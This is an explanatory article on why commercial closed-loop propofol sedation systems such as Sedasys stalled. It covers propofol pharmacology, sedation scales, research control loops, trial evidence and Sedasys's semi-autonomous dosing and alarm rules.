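# Why commercial closed-loop sedation and anaesthesia systems stalled

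## Propofol, levels of sedation and automatic dosing

A closed-loop sedation or anaesthesia system measures a patient's state and automatically adjusts the drug dose. Researchers have built such systems since 1950, but few have become commercial products. The best known, Sedasys, gave the drug propofol during routine endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Sedasys in 2013. Its maker, a Johnson and Johnson company, announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling the machine, as Mahmoud and Mason (2018) recount in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*.

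One explanation for why these systems stalled is that the safety evidence was too limited. A rival explanation is that anaesthesia professionals (anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists, who train to give general anaesthesia) blocked a competitor. Others are the conditions of the approval, a poor fit with the way endoscopy units work, and the small gain to buyers. All of these explanations depend on what propofol does to a patient, who may give it, and what happens when someone gets too much.

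### How propofol acts

Propofol is a fast, short-acting sedative and anaesthetic that clinicians inject or infuse into a vein. Its mechanism is poorly understood, like that of all general anaesthetics, according to the FDA's *DIPRIVAN (propofol injectable emulsion), for intravenous use*, the official US label for one brand of the drug. Propofol probably strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that reduces nerve cell activity.

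A full anaesthetic dose of propofol usually makes a patient unconscious within 40 seconds of the start of the injection, roughly the time blood takes to get from the arm to the brain. The level in the brain takes a few minutes to catch up with the level in the blood, with a half-time of one to three minutes, so sedation can keep deepening after the injection ends. The review *Biophysical Model* puts the peak effect at about two minutes and the duration at five to ten minutes.

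Propofol wears off partly because the liver breaks it down and partly because it moves from the blood into other tissues. This movement accounts for about half of the early fall in the blood level. During long infusions, the drug builds up in those tissues and recovery slows. In a simulation in *Pharmacological profiles and mechanism of action of remimazolam for ICU sedation*, propofol's blood level took 14 minutes to halve after a three-hour infusion. Most colonoscopies last less than half an hour, so patients wake soon after dosing stops.

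Propofol can produce light sedation or general anaesthesia, depending on the dose. The FDA recommends 25 to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for sedation, and 100 to 200 for surgery under general anaesthesia. Later in an operation, the anaesthetic rate should come down to between 50 and 100, which overlaps with the range for sedation, so no pump setting marks the point where sedation becomes general anaesthesia.

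Propofol also suppresses breathing. Among adults given the usual dose for starting general anaesthesia (2 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram), 43% stopped breathing for a time, and 12% did so for more than a minute. That dose is four to five times what the FDA suggests for starting sedation by slow injection, so the figures overstate the danger of careful sedation, but they indicate what can happen after a few more pushes of the syringe. Blood pressure also falls, sometimes by more than 30%.

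### Levels of sedation

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) divides the effect of sedative drugs into four levels. Ipas' *Appendix B* reprints the ASA's current text, last amended in October 2024.

| Level | Response | Airway | Breathing | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Normal response to voice | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Moderate sedation | Purposeful response to voice or light touch | Needs no help | Adequate | Usually maintained |
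| Deep sedation | Purposeful response only to repeated or painful stimulation | May need help | May be inadequate | Usually maintained |
| General anaesthesia | No response, even to pain | Often needs help | Frequently inadequate | May be impaired |

Reflex withdrawal from pain does not count as a purposeful response. The levels of sedation lie on a continuum, and it is not always possible to predict which level a patient will reach. The society therefore expects anyone aiming for moderate sedation to be able to rescue a patient who enters deep sedation, and anyone aiming for deep sedation to be able to rescue a patient who enters general anaesthesia.

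In a statement first approved in 2004, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004) advises that patients on propofol receive the care appropriate to deep sedation even when the plan is moderate sedation, because the depth of sedation can change quickly and no drug reverses propofol's effects.

Researchers who need a finer measure score patients on the Modified Observer's Assessment of Alertness/Sedation scale (MOAA/S), which runs from 5 to 0.

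| Score | What the patient does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Responds readily to their name in a normal tone |
| 4 | Responds sluggishly to their name in a normal tone |
| 3 | Responds only to their name called loudly or repeatedly |
| 2 | Responds only to mild prodding or shaking |
| 1 | Responds only to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle |
| 0 | Does not respond to the painful squeeze |

The scale does not correspond exactly to the four levels. By the society's wording, a patient who responds to a light prod (a score of 2) is still moderately sedated. But *Pharmacodynamic modeling of moderate sedation and rationale for dosing using midazolam, propofol*, an analysis of endoscopy patients, counted any score below 4 as too deep for moderate sedation.

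Patients also differ greatly in how much drug takes them from one score to the next. In *Association of Polymorphisms in Pharmacogenetic Candidate Genes with Propofol Susceptibility*, a study of people going under anaesthesia, the average total dose rose from 59 milligrams at a score of 4 to 92 at a score of 0. Each step down the scale took only 8 to 10 milligrams more, but the standard deviation between patients at any one score was about 20 milligrams or higher, so a dose that leaves one patient drowsy can make another unresponsive. The slowest patient took 20 times as long to go under as the fastest.

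Experienced staff also sedate patients more deeply than they intend. Bloom, Wyler and colleagues (2020), in *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy*, attached brain-wave monitors to 119 outpatients. Nurse anaesthetists supervised by anaesthesiologists gave the propofol, aiming for moderate to deep sedation without seeing the readings. In 118 patients the readings reached the range for general anaesthesia, and 33 of the patients had burst suppression, a pattern in which the brain's electrical activity repeatedly cuts out. The study covered one hospital, where staff gave propofol without an opioid and so perhaps needed more of it, and a brain-wave index differs from the society's test of whether pain rouses the patient. Still, it is hard to attribute a result of 118 out of 119 to these limitations alone. The one exception had received mostly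 a steady infusion, with no extra injections after it began, which hints that smoother dosing can keep a patient at a lighter level.

Green, Roback and colleagues (2026), in *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 2*, call responsiveness a crude and indirect guide to whether a patient is breathing properly. They would use it to judge comfort, and measure ventilation directly to judge safety. In their view, a patient who keeps breathing well is safe whether or not they respond to a voice.

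A separate scale describes how ill a patient is before any drug. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2014) puts a normal healthy person in physical status class I. Class II covers mild disease of the body as a whole, such as well-controlled diabetes or high blood pressure, and also takes in current smokers and people with a body mass index between 30 and 40. Class III means severe disease, for example poorly controlled diabetes, chronic obstructive lung disease or a body mass index of 40 or more. (Three further classes run up to brain death.)

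Sedasys was only for patients in classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status system. The society cautions that the class alone does not predict risk, and Green and colleagues want to give it less weight in sedation or drop it. They cite a study of about 139,000 sedated children in which major complications were rare but nearly twice as common above class II, at about 9 in 10,000 compared with about 5 in 10,000 for the rest.

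### Two ways to sedate a patient for endoscopy

American endoscopy units mostly choose between two methods. In the older one, a nurse working under the endoscopist gives midazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, and an opioid painkiller such as fentanyl, usually aiming for moderate sedation. Nurse sedation is also common outside endoscopy. According to Unbound Medicine's *Non-Operating Room Anesthesia*, specially trained nurses sedate most class I and II patients who have procedures outside the operating room.

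The alternative is to bring in an anaesthesia professional, who gives propofol and usually sedates the patient more deeply. The share of outpatient colonoscopies in the United States that involved anaesthesia services rose from 16.7% in 2006 to 58.1% in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* (Sneyd, 2022). Sneyd adds that the change was expensive and barely changed measures of how well doctors performed the procedure.

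Propofol's clearest advantage is quick recovery. Apfelbaum, Gross and colleagues (2018), in *Practice Guidelines for Moderate Procedural Sedation and Analgesia 2018*, pooled randomised trials and found that patients recovered faster from propofol than from midazolam, with no clear difference in how often blood oxygen fell.

The two methods differ more sharply in what staff can do after giving too much. Naloxone reverses opioids and flumazenil reverses midazolam, within 15 minutes in trials. Propofol has no antidote, and the FDA's instructions for an overdose are to stop the drug at once and ventilate the patient with oxygen. The randomised trial *Reversal of Propofol-induced Depression of the Hypoxic Ventilatory Response by BK-channel Blocker* tested a possible remedy, ENA-001, an experimental drug that stimulates breathing.

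The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Fifteen minutes is a long time to go without breathing. When a patient on midazolam and an opioid stops breathing, Apfelbaum and colleagues tell staff to rouse the patient, give oxygen and ventilate, then give the antidotes if those measures are not enough. So the older method also needs someone in the room who can keep an airway open.

On propofol's label, the FDA restricts the drug's use for both sedation and general anaesthesia to "persons trained in the administration of general anesthesia" who take no part in the procedure itself. This rules out the endoscopist performing the procedure, even one with the right training, and ordinary sedation nurses, who lack that training. For intensive care patients already on a ventilator, the label requires only skill in critical care and airway management.

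US doctors may depart from a drug's label, but some states have their own rules about propofol, and Sneyd describes its use in the US as limited to anaesthetists. Whether this restriction makes sense is disputed. Apfelbaum and colleagues, writing for the ASA and five other bodies, class propofol among drugs "intended for general anesthesia" and want patients who receive it to have the care that general anaesthesia requires. Green and colleagues reply that this category has no basis in evidence or pharmacology, because nearly every sedative can produce any depth of sedation at the right dose. They add that essentially all the drugs in modern procedural sedation are used off-label.

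Both sides have a professional interest in the outcome. Anaesthesiologists wrote much of the first guideline. Emergency physicians, who routinely sedate patients without them, organised the second, and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy endorsed it. The outcome data support the looser view, at least for trained teams. Bloom and colleagues cite a retrospective study of about 36,000 endoscopy patients who were given propofol by non-anaesthesia staff. None died or needed a breathing tube, and fewer than 0.2% needed help with ventilation.

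### Open and closed loops

An open-loop control system acts without measuring the result. A home boiler on a timer, for example, runs from six to eight whether the house is cold or warm. A thermostat closes the loop by reading the room temperature and switching the boiler on or off accordingly.

An open-loop drug system delivers a set or calculated dose without measuring its effect. Target-controlled infusion, in which a pump uses a model of the drug to reach a concentration the clinician has chosen, is open-loop however elaborate the model. A closed-loop system measures the drug's effect on the patient and changes the dose itself. Mahmoud and Mason list its parts as a monitor, a pump and the software that connects them. They also allow for a human controller, such as an anaesthetist who closes the loop manually by watching the patient's breathing and turning down the pump.

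Propofol is hard to dose automatically because its effect lags behind the dose. The FDA tells clinicians to wait three to five minutes between adjustments to see the effect of the last one. If software added more drug every few seconds while the patient was still too awake, doses that had not yet taken effect would build up, and sedation would keep deepening after the software stopped adding drug.

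The measurement is imprecise too. Many experimental systems adjust the dose using the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity. In the study of people going under anaesthesia, the average BIS fell from 86 at an alertness score of 4 to 60 at a score of 0, or 6 to 8 points for each step. Among patients with the same score, BIS had a standard deviation of 6 to 11 points, about as large as the difference between steps. A single reading can therefore distinguish a drowsy patient from an unresponsive one fairly well, but not one score from the next.

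The controller also cannot remove propofol from the patient, so if it has given too much, it can only stop the pump.

### Why a dose is hard to reverse

A dose of propofol is hard to reverse, even though its effect fades in minutes. Nobody can take the drug back out, and a patient who has had too much may not breathe until it wears off. That may be too late, because a brain without oxygen can suffer permanent injury within minutes. "Hard to reverse" here means that nobody can withdraw the action and that its harm becomes permanent unless someone intervenes in time.

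The ASA defines rescue as an intervention by a practitioner skilled in airway management and advanced life support, who corrects the failing breathing, low oxygen or low blood pressure and returns the patient to the intended level of sedation. Rescue is often simple. Bloom and colleagues counted 13 episodes in which low blood oxygen required action, and staff ended every one by lifting the patient's chin or sliding a soft tube into the nose. Without someone there to do this, the same dose in the same patient could have caused brain damage or death. Lasting harm from an overdose therefore depends less on its size than on who is in the room and how soon they notice.

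How soon they notice depends on the monitor. A pulse oximeter, the clip on the finger, measures oxygen in the blood, which starts to fall only some time after breathing has stopped. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath and detects the stop almost at once. Many units routinely give extra oxygen through the nose, which lengthens the oximeter's delay because the patient can go longer without breathing before blood oxygen falls. For patients on extra oxygen, Green and colleagues regard capnography as the only monitoring that detects failing ventilation promptly.

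## Automated anaesthesia in research, from 1950 to 2026

The first machine to dose an anaesthetic automatically was controlled by the patient's brain waves. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the anaesthesiologist Albert Faulconer and his colleague Reginald Bickford had sorted the brain waves of patients on ether into seven patterns, from light anaesthesia to a flat line. The brain's total electrical output fell steadily as anaesthesia deepened, and around 1950 they built a machine that used this decline to set the dose.

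*The Quest for Anesthetic Depth* (Spittler, Bacon and Perkins, 2002) describes a simple mechanism. Two electrodes on the scalp recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity. A circuit added up the voltage over time and turned the total into pulses. The pulses drove a relay that made a syringe pump inject small fixed doses, either of thiopental into a vein or of ether into the breathing circuit. Strong brain activity produced frequent pulses and therefore frequent doses. As anaesthesia deepened, the pulses and doses became less frequent. The anaesthetist chose the depth by adjusting how much the circuit amplified the signal.

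In animals, the machine held a steady level of anaesthesia for two or three days without anyone touching it. In 1950 the team reported on 50 patients having major abdominal surgery. They thought the machine could hold a constant level better than an anaesthetist could, because the EEG changed many seconds before any sign an anaesthetist could see.

The machine never caught on. Spittler and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that it needed constant supervision and that new drugs, especially muscle relaxants, overtook it. The second reason fits, because the machine kept patients still by taking them down to burst suppression. Once anaesthetists could stop movement with a relaxant, they no longer needed anaesthesia that deep.

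### From one drug to three

Computer-controlled loops date from the 1980s. The figures below come from the review of the main research groups in *Robotic Anesthesia* (Wehbe, 2014), a doctoral thesis from McGill University. Methohexital is a barbiturate anaesthetic, remifentanil is a very short-acting opioid, and mivacurium and rocuronium are muscle relaxants.

| System | Drugs under automatic control | Signal | Test and result |
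|---|---|---|---|
| Schwilden, 1987 | Methohexital | Median EEG frequency | 13 volunteers; in the target range 75% of the time |
| Kenny, 1999 | Propofol | Brain's electrical response to sounds | 100 patients; close to target 65% of the time |
| CLADS, India, 2007 | Propofol | BIS | 40 patients; within 10 points of target 87% of the time, 77% by hand |
| Foch Hospital, France, 2011 | Propofol and remifentanil | BIS | 167 patients; more time between 40 and 60 than by hand |
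| Rostock, Germany, 2011 | Propofol and mivacurium | BIS; electrical activity of muscle | 20 patients; within 10% of the BIS target 65% of the time |
| McSleepy, Canada, 2013 | Propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium | BIS; heart rate and blood pressure; muscle contraction | 186 patients; closer control than by hand |

After the FDA approved the BIS monitor in 1996, BIS became the usual signal, though it was not obviously the best one. Kenny's group first controlled propofol using the brain's response to sounds and stayed within 5% of target 65% of the time. When they switched to BIS, the figure dropped to 34%. The comparison is weak because the BIS study had only ten patients, who had a different kind of operation and different pain relief. But *How is remifentanil dosed without dedicated indicator?* (Aubouin–Pairault, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) lists practical advantages of BIS: many hospitals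 already owned the monitor, engineers had tested models of how it responds to drugs, and clinicians agreed on a target range of 40 to 60.

Researchers have tested the Indian system, CLADS (closed-loop anaesthesia delivery system), in unusually varied conditions. Its developers used it on heart surgery patients, on intensive care patients at a lighter BIS target of 70, and for operations at an altitude of 3,505 metres. In a later trial of 242 patients at several hospitals, it again kept BIS near the target for longer than manual control did, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*.

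The group at Foch Hospital, near Paris, started by automating propofol alone and then added remifentanil, using BIS to control both drugs. They also tested the loops in difficult cases. In 20 lung transplants, the propofol loop kept BIS between 40 and 60 for 84% of the time. In 67 patients having rigid bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a metal tube into the windpipe, the two-drug loop did no better than the anaesthetists. The procedure is short, which leaves a controller little time to adapt, and muscle activity contaminated the EEG.

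McSleepy, from McGill, automates the most. It controls unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation from the first dose to waking. It adjusts propofol using BIS, remifentanil using the McGill group's pain score, which is calculated from heart rate and blood pressure, and rocuronium using a sensor of muscle contraction. The anaesthetist presets the first doses. In the 186-patient trial, patients on McSleepy spent less time outside the targets and came off the breathing tube sooner than those whose anaesthetists dosed by hand.

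The McGill group then ran McSleepy on 20 thyroid surgery patients in Pisa, Italy, with the anaesthesiologist in charge sitting in Montreal. The link was a standard internet connection with remote-desktop software and Skype. The group counted a case as a success if the local anaesthetic team did not have to step in, so there was a local team in Pisa ready to do so. (Wehbe helped build McSleepy, and the group's leader supervised the thesis, so this is the developers' own account.)

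### One loop, step by step

Take a loop that gives propofol and aims for a BIS of 50. Every few seconds the computer reads the latest BIS from the monitor and works out the error:

e = BIS − 50

A positive error means that the patient is too lightly anaesthetised and needs more drug. Many research loops convert the error into a dose with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

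u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here u is the correction to a starting dose, and Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that the designer tunes. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists keeps changing the dose. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and can begin to reduce the dose while BIS is still above 50 but falling quickly. Some systems use the result as a pump rate, and others use it as the target concentration for a target-controlled infusion pump.

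The drug next has to travel through the body. Raymond, Moussa and colleagues (2025), in *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics*, use a common model that treats the blood, muscle, fat and brain as linked compartments. For a pump rate R, the blood concentration Cb changes as follows:

dCb/dt = R/V − (k10 + k12 + k13)·Cb + k12·Cm + k13·Cf

V is the volume of the blood compartment, and Cm and Cf are the concentrations in muscle and fat. k10 sets how fast the body eliminates the drug, while k12 and k13 set how fast the drug moves between the blood and the other two tissues. Muscle responds about 10 times more slowly than blood, and fat about 100 times more slowly. As both fill with the drug over a long operation, the pump rate that was right in the first hour becomes too high by the third.

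A second equation describes the lag between blood and brain, where Ce is the concentration in the brain (the "effect-site" concentration):

dCe/dt = ke·(Cb − Ce)

The drug level in the brain approaches the level in the blood faster when the gap between them is larger. Suppose the half-time is two minutes, which makes ke about 0.35 per minute. If the pump raises the blood level to 3 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL) and holds it there, the brain level reaches 1.5 µg/mL after two minutes, 2.25 after four and about 2.8 after eight.

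The last step runs from the brain concentration to the BIS reading. Researchers usually describe it with an S-shaped dose-response curve. With round numbers chosen for illustration, and C for the brain concentration, the curve is:

BIS = 95 − 95·C²/(C² + C50²)

With no drug, the monitor reads 95. C50, the drug concentration that halves this reading, varies from patient to patient, and nobody knows it in advance.

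| C50 of the patient (µg/mL) | BIS at 3 µg/mL | Concentration that gives a BIS of 50 (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 61 | 3.8 |

A pump that holds every patient at 3 µg/mL suits the patient with intermediate sensitivity, but it leaves the sensitive patient, whose C50 is 2 µg/mL, far too deep and the resistant patient slightly too light.

Feedback corrects this without anyone having to measure C50. Suppose the controller starts everyone at 3 µg/mL and subtracts 0.02 µg/mL for each point that BIS is below 50. At a reading of 29, it lowers the sensitive patient's concentration by about 0.4 µg/mL. As BIS rises, the reduction shrinks. With the proportional term alone, the patient settles at 2.68 µg/mL and a BIS of 34, which is still too deep. BIS can't reach 50 this way because the controller keeps the concentration below 3 µg/mL only while BIS is below 50. The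 integral term keeps lowering the concentration until BIS reaches 50, at 1.9 µg/mL.

Adding remifentanil complicates the controller's design because remifentanil also lowers BIS. The model that Raymond and colleagues use divides each drug's concentration by its own C50 and calculates BIS from the sum. Many pairs of doses therefore give a BIS of 50, and the designer needs a rule for choosing between them. The French group assumed that a small change in BIS reflects pain, so their controller responds by adjusting only remifentanil. It adjusts both drugs when the change is larger. If it has raised remifentanil more than three times in a row, it raises propofol as well.

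### Where loops fail

Delay causes the most trouble. A controller that keeps correcting before BIS has responded overshoots, first one way and then the other. Early controllers that simply switched the pump on and off did this badly. The monitor adds to the delay because it averages the EEG over time. When Pilge and colleagues fed an artificial EEG into three commercial monitors, the readings lagged by 14 to 155 seconds.

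Differences between patients make the delay harder to manage. Halfway down the example curve, an extra 1 µg/mL lowers BIS by about 24 points in the patient with a C50 of 2 and by about 16 in the patient with a C50 of 3. Constants that suit the average patient are therefore too aggressive for a sensitive one, who is also most at risk from an overdose.

Designers have tried several remedies. After seeing oscillations, Kenny's group had the controller set the drug concentration in the brain instead of the blood. *Robotic Anesthesia – A Vision for the Future of Anesthesia* explains that the CLADS algorithm allows for the delays before BIS responds and propofol reaches its peak effect. Model predictive control is more ambitious. The computer simulates the next few minutes under different doses, picks the best course, gives the first step and then recalculates. PID controllers cannot look ahead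 in this way, a weakness noted in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*. However, model predictive control depends on an accurate model of the patient. Raymond and colleagues tested their version on one simulated patient and assumed that exact drug concentrations were available to the computer, which is impossible in an operating theatre. Moore and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning, where software improves through trial and error, and it kept healthy volunteers on propofol closer to target than a conventional technique did.

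A separate problem is that the electrodes pick up forehead muscle activity and interference from nearby electrical equipment along with brain activity. Muscle activity can raise BIS in a patient who is already deeply anaesthetised, and a simple controller would respond by giving more propofol. Faulconer and Bickford spent much of their effort on electrical interference. More recently, *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries* described an attempt to detect faulty readings before they affect the dose. The French controller receives the monitor's measures of signal quality and muscle activity as well as BIS.

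Designers also put hard limits on the dose as a last safeguard. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020), a trial in Brussels, capped propofol at 3 µg/mL and remifentanil at 8 ng/mL. A cap protects sensitive patients but can leave resistant ones with too little drug. On the example curve, the propofol cap would keep a patient with a C50 of 4 from going below a BIS of 61. Something like this seems to have happened in the trial, because even in this research setting, the anaesthetists, who were expert users, overrode the propofol cap in 9 of the 45 closed-loop patients and the remifentanil cap in 13.

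Even with a perfect signal, a patient can be conscious at a BIS reading that looks safe. Spittler and colleagues cite reports of patients who were aware during surgery despite adequate BIS values, in one case at a BIS of 47. A loop holding BIS at a target of 50 would not detect that a patient was awake at that reading. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) discusses two teams that built rival indices. The teams found that BIS classified patients' states correctly 84% and 87% of the time, compared with 88% and 93% for their own indices.

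BIS is an even poorer guide to pain. Aubouin–Pairault and colleagues point out that its makers designed it to measure unconsciousness, and cite a review that found no link between changes in BIS and painful stimuli. Several pain monitors are on sale, but none is widely accepted. To find out what anaesthetists go by instead, the team analysed records of 831 operations in Seoul and Grenoble. Only blood pressure consistently predicted a change in remifentanil. Anaesthetists raised the dose when pressure was high or had risen over a minute or two, and lowered it after five to seven minutes of low, stable or falling pressure. Even so, BIS-guided remifentanil has given good results in trials for two decades. One possible reason is that the controller's rules and limits keep the dose within a sensible range most of the time, whatever BIS is measuring.

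### Trials and what patients gain

Most trials judge a loop by how closely it holds the index to its target. The most common measure is time in range, usually the share of the operation with BIS between 40 and 60. Other measures use the performance error, which is the gap between reading and target as a percentage of the target. A reading of 60 against a target of 50 is an error of 20%. The median size of these errors shows how far off target the patient usually was, and wobble measures how much the error varied. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) added the median error size to wobble and divided the sum by time in range to get a single score, where lower is better. It compared a Chinese company's closed-loop pump with manual adjustment in 180 patients at three hospitals, and the closed loop performed better.

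In 2026 Felippe and colleagues pooled 17 closed-loop trials, with 1,898 patients, in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that closed loops increased the time within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. They also reduced time below 40 without increasing time above 60, and patients came off the breathing tube sooner. Both groups used the same amount of propofol and of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* adds that the gain amounts to about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation, that time below 40 fell by 17.2%, and that the breathing tube came out 1.7 minutes earlier on average.

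The figures of 17.6% and 17.2% are so close that nearly all the extra time in range seems to have come from reducing the time spent too deep. Anaesthetists working by hand seem to err on the deep side, which is understandable because a patient who is too lightly anaesthetised may wake up during surgery. The loops reduced the time spent too deep without increasing the time spent too light. Total propofol use did not change, so they may have done this mainly by timing the drug better.

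Computers almost certainly hold BIS steadier than people do. Wingert and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 15 studies in which the gain in time in range was 17.4%, almost the same figure, though the two analyses probably share many trials. However, the comparison favours the machine because a closed loop controls only the number used to measure performance in the trial, while an anaesthetist has other things to attend to and may have good reasons to depart from the target. In an early trial by Struys's group, the anaesthetists in the control group went by clinical signs and did not aim for a BIS target.

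It is less clear whether patients notice any of this, since someone who is asleep cannot tell that they left the operating theatre a minute or two earlier. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann) found a similar saving of 1.3 minutes in recovery from propofol, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes. If steadier control helps patients, it is more likely to do so by preventing the after-effects of overly deep anaesthesia, such as confusion or poor memory.

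Joosten and colleagues tested this idea by randomising 90 patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to three closed loops at once. One was the French propofol and remifentanil controller, another gave fluids, and the third ran the ventilator. A week after surgery, the patients took a 30-point test of memory, attention and other mental skills. The median score had dropped by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the closed-loop group. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.033) and was still present at three months.

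This result is encouraging but fragile. When the researchers reanalysed the results with a standard method that adjusts for each patient's starting score, the difference at one week shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer significant (P = 0.14). More detailed tests of memory and mental control showed no difference between the groups, and neither did questionnaires on quality of life and recovery. Complications and hospital stays were similar. Joosten and colleagues concede that a one-point change is probably undetectable in daily life, and that they cannot tell which of the three loops was responsible. The closed-loop patients also had different anaesthetists, all of them trial investigators. One author co-founded a company with patents on this kind of drug delivery.

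The link between deep anaesthesia and mental decline is uncertain. In the Brussels trial, patients who spent longer below 40 lost slightly more points, but the correlation (r = 0.22) accounts for only about 5% of the variation between patients. Joosten and colleagues cite earlier work in which avoiding deep anaesthesia reduced cognitive impairment three months after surgery. However, researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis used the EEG to lighten anaesthesia in older patients having major surgery, and WashU Medicine reports that this did not prevent delirium afterwards. Anaesthetists made the adjustments, so the study did not test closed loops, but it did test the theory that loops would help by keeping patients lighter. Balanced-2, a trial listed by TrialX, is designed to settle the question by randomising patients at high risk of delirium to light or deep anaesthesia.

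These trials are too small to rule out rare but serious harm. An estimated 950 of the patients in the 2026 meta-analysis had closed-loop anaesthesia. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

So far, automation has most clearly helped the anaesthetist. In a trial of CLADS, anaesthetists who gave propofol by hand changed the pump rate a median of 30 times per patient, and the loop took over that work. Aubouin–Pairault and colleagues, who are developing such systems, say that loops that also control remifentanil keep vital signs steadier and reduce workload, but they see no evidence that these loops improve outcomes for patients. Wingert and colleagues list this lack of convincing benefit among the obstacles to wider use in the United States, along with regulation, safety and liability.

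## How Sedasys chose its doses, and its career to withdrawal

With Sedasys, a clinician chose the infusion rate, and the machine checked the patient's breathing, blood oxygen and responsiveness for signs that the rate should be reduced. Unlike the research loops, it did not adjust the dose to reach a target reading. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), which accompanied the approval, gives the rules in enough detail to work through a case.

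### Setting and raising the rate

Sedasys had two main parts. A bedside unit stayed with the patient from preparation to recovery and measured blood oxygen, blood pressure and the heart's electrical activity. A larger unit stayed in the procedure room and held the propofol pump, the capnograph and the software. A tube at the nose and mouth delivered oxygen and sampled the patient's breath.

The patient also held a handset. The machine gave an audible prompt and made the handset vibrate, and the patient answered by squeezing a switch. The screen showed how long each answer took. Egan, in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, explains that the test was meant to detect the moment when a patient stops responding to "shout and shake", so that staff could prevent long periods of deep sedation. (Egan, a physician at the University of Utah, advised Sedasys's maker and owned a small stake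 in the company that invented it.)

For a 70 kg patient, a nurse might have entered an initial rate of 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), or 3.5 milligrams of propofol a minute. Sedasys accepted initial rates of up to 75 µg/kg/min, the top of the propofol label's range for sedation.

The software then calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight, the entered rate and the guidance on the label. A loading dose makes the drug take effect sooner than the steady rate alone would. Sedasys gave it over three minutes and then switched automatically to the entered rate. According to Egan, this imitated target-controlled infusion without using a full model of the drug.

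If the patient was still uncomfortable, the nurse could request a higher rate, but only once every three minutes, the lower end of the three-to-five-minute wait between adjustments specified on the label. The size of the increase depended on how the patient had been responding to the handset.

Egan adds that the doses were chosen for patients who would also receive fentanyl. The two drugs strengthen each other's effects, and fentanyl also slows breathing. Sedasys delivered only propofol, so the team gave the fentanyl separately and the machine could respond only to the combined effect.

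If a patient could not use the handset, for example because of deafness or severe arthritis, a member of the team answered the machine's prompt instead, so the check on responsiveness depended on the team's own judgement. Sedasys's maker tried this on 20 of the 96 patients in its two feasibility studies, though some of those 20 had no impairment. As the only extra precaution, the machine required confirmation before raising the rate by more than 25 µg/kg/min. (The FDA's summary gives this figure in milligrams, which must be a misprint, since 25 milligrams would be more than 300 times the initial cap.)

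### What the machine did when readings worsened

Sedasys gave propofol only if it had an oxygen supply, and it raised the oxygen flow before adjusting the dose. Its alarms had two levels, yellow for a developing problem and red for a serious one.

| Reading | What the machine did | What it left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen at 96% or above | Gave oxygen at 2 litres a minute | Could set the flow anywhere from 2 to 8 |
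| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised oxygen to 8 litres a minute | Nothing |
| Yellow alarm: blood oxygen down to 92%, or breathing slowing or stopping | Paused propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered | Checking the patient |
| Blood oxygen at 88% or below | Raised oxygen to 12 litres a minute | Nothing further |
| Red alarm: blood oxygen down to 85%, or apnoea (no breathing) | Stopped propofol | Treating the patient, then restarting the drug by hand |
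| Red alarm: heart rate, blood pressure or carbon dioxide out of range | Sounded the alarm and left the dose alone | Deciding whether to stop the drug |

The readings in the last row are poor signs of oversedation, which explains the apparent omission. Low blood pressure during a colonoscopy, for example, may come from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex that makes people faint, and reducing the propofol may not be the right treatment for that.

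Raising the oxygen flow at 96% saturation could delay Sedasys's oxygen alarms at 92% and 85%, because extra oxygen can keep the oximeter reading high while breathing fails. The oximeter was also accurate only to within 2 percentage points, or 3 if the patient moved. Sedasys therefore relied on the capnograph for early warning. This trade-off seems reasonable, since the extra oxygen also gives staff more time to act.

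### Why it was only semi-autonomous

For Sedasys the FDA created a new regulatory category, computer-assisted personalised sedation. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists a "negative feedback control system algorithm" among the features of such a machine. In a BIS loop, negative feedback can raise or lower the dose, but in Sedasys it could only lower it. The FDA's term "semi-autonomous" fits because the machine could pause, slow or stop the drug by itself if the patient seemed too deeply sedated, but if sedation was too light, it gave more only when a person asked for it.

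The machine did calculate the loading dose itself, but it used the patient's weight and the entered rate, not any measurement of the dose's effect. It also restarted the infusion by itself after a yellow alarm. Strictly speaking, that was an increase from zero, but only to a rate below the one a person had set.

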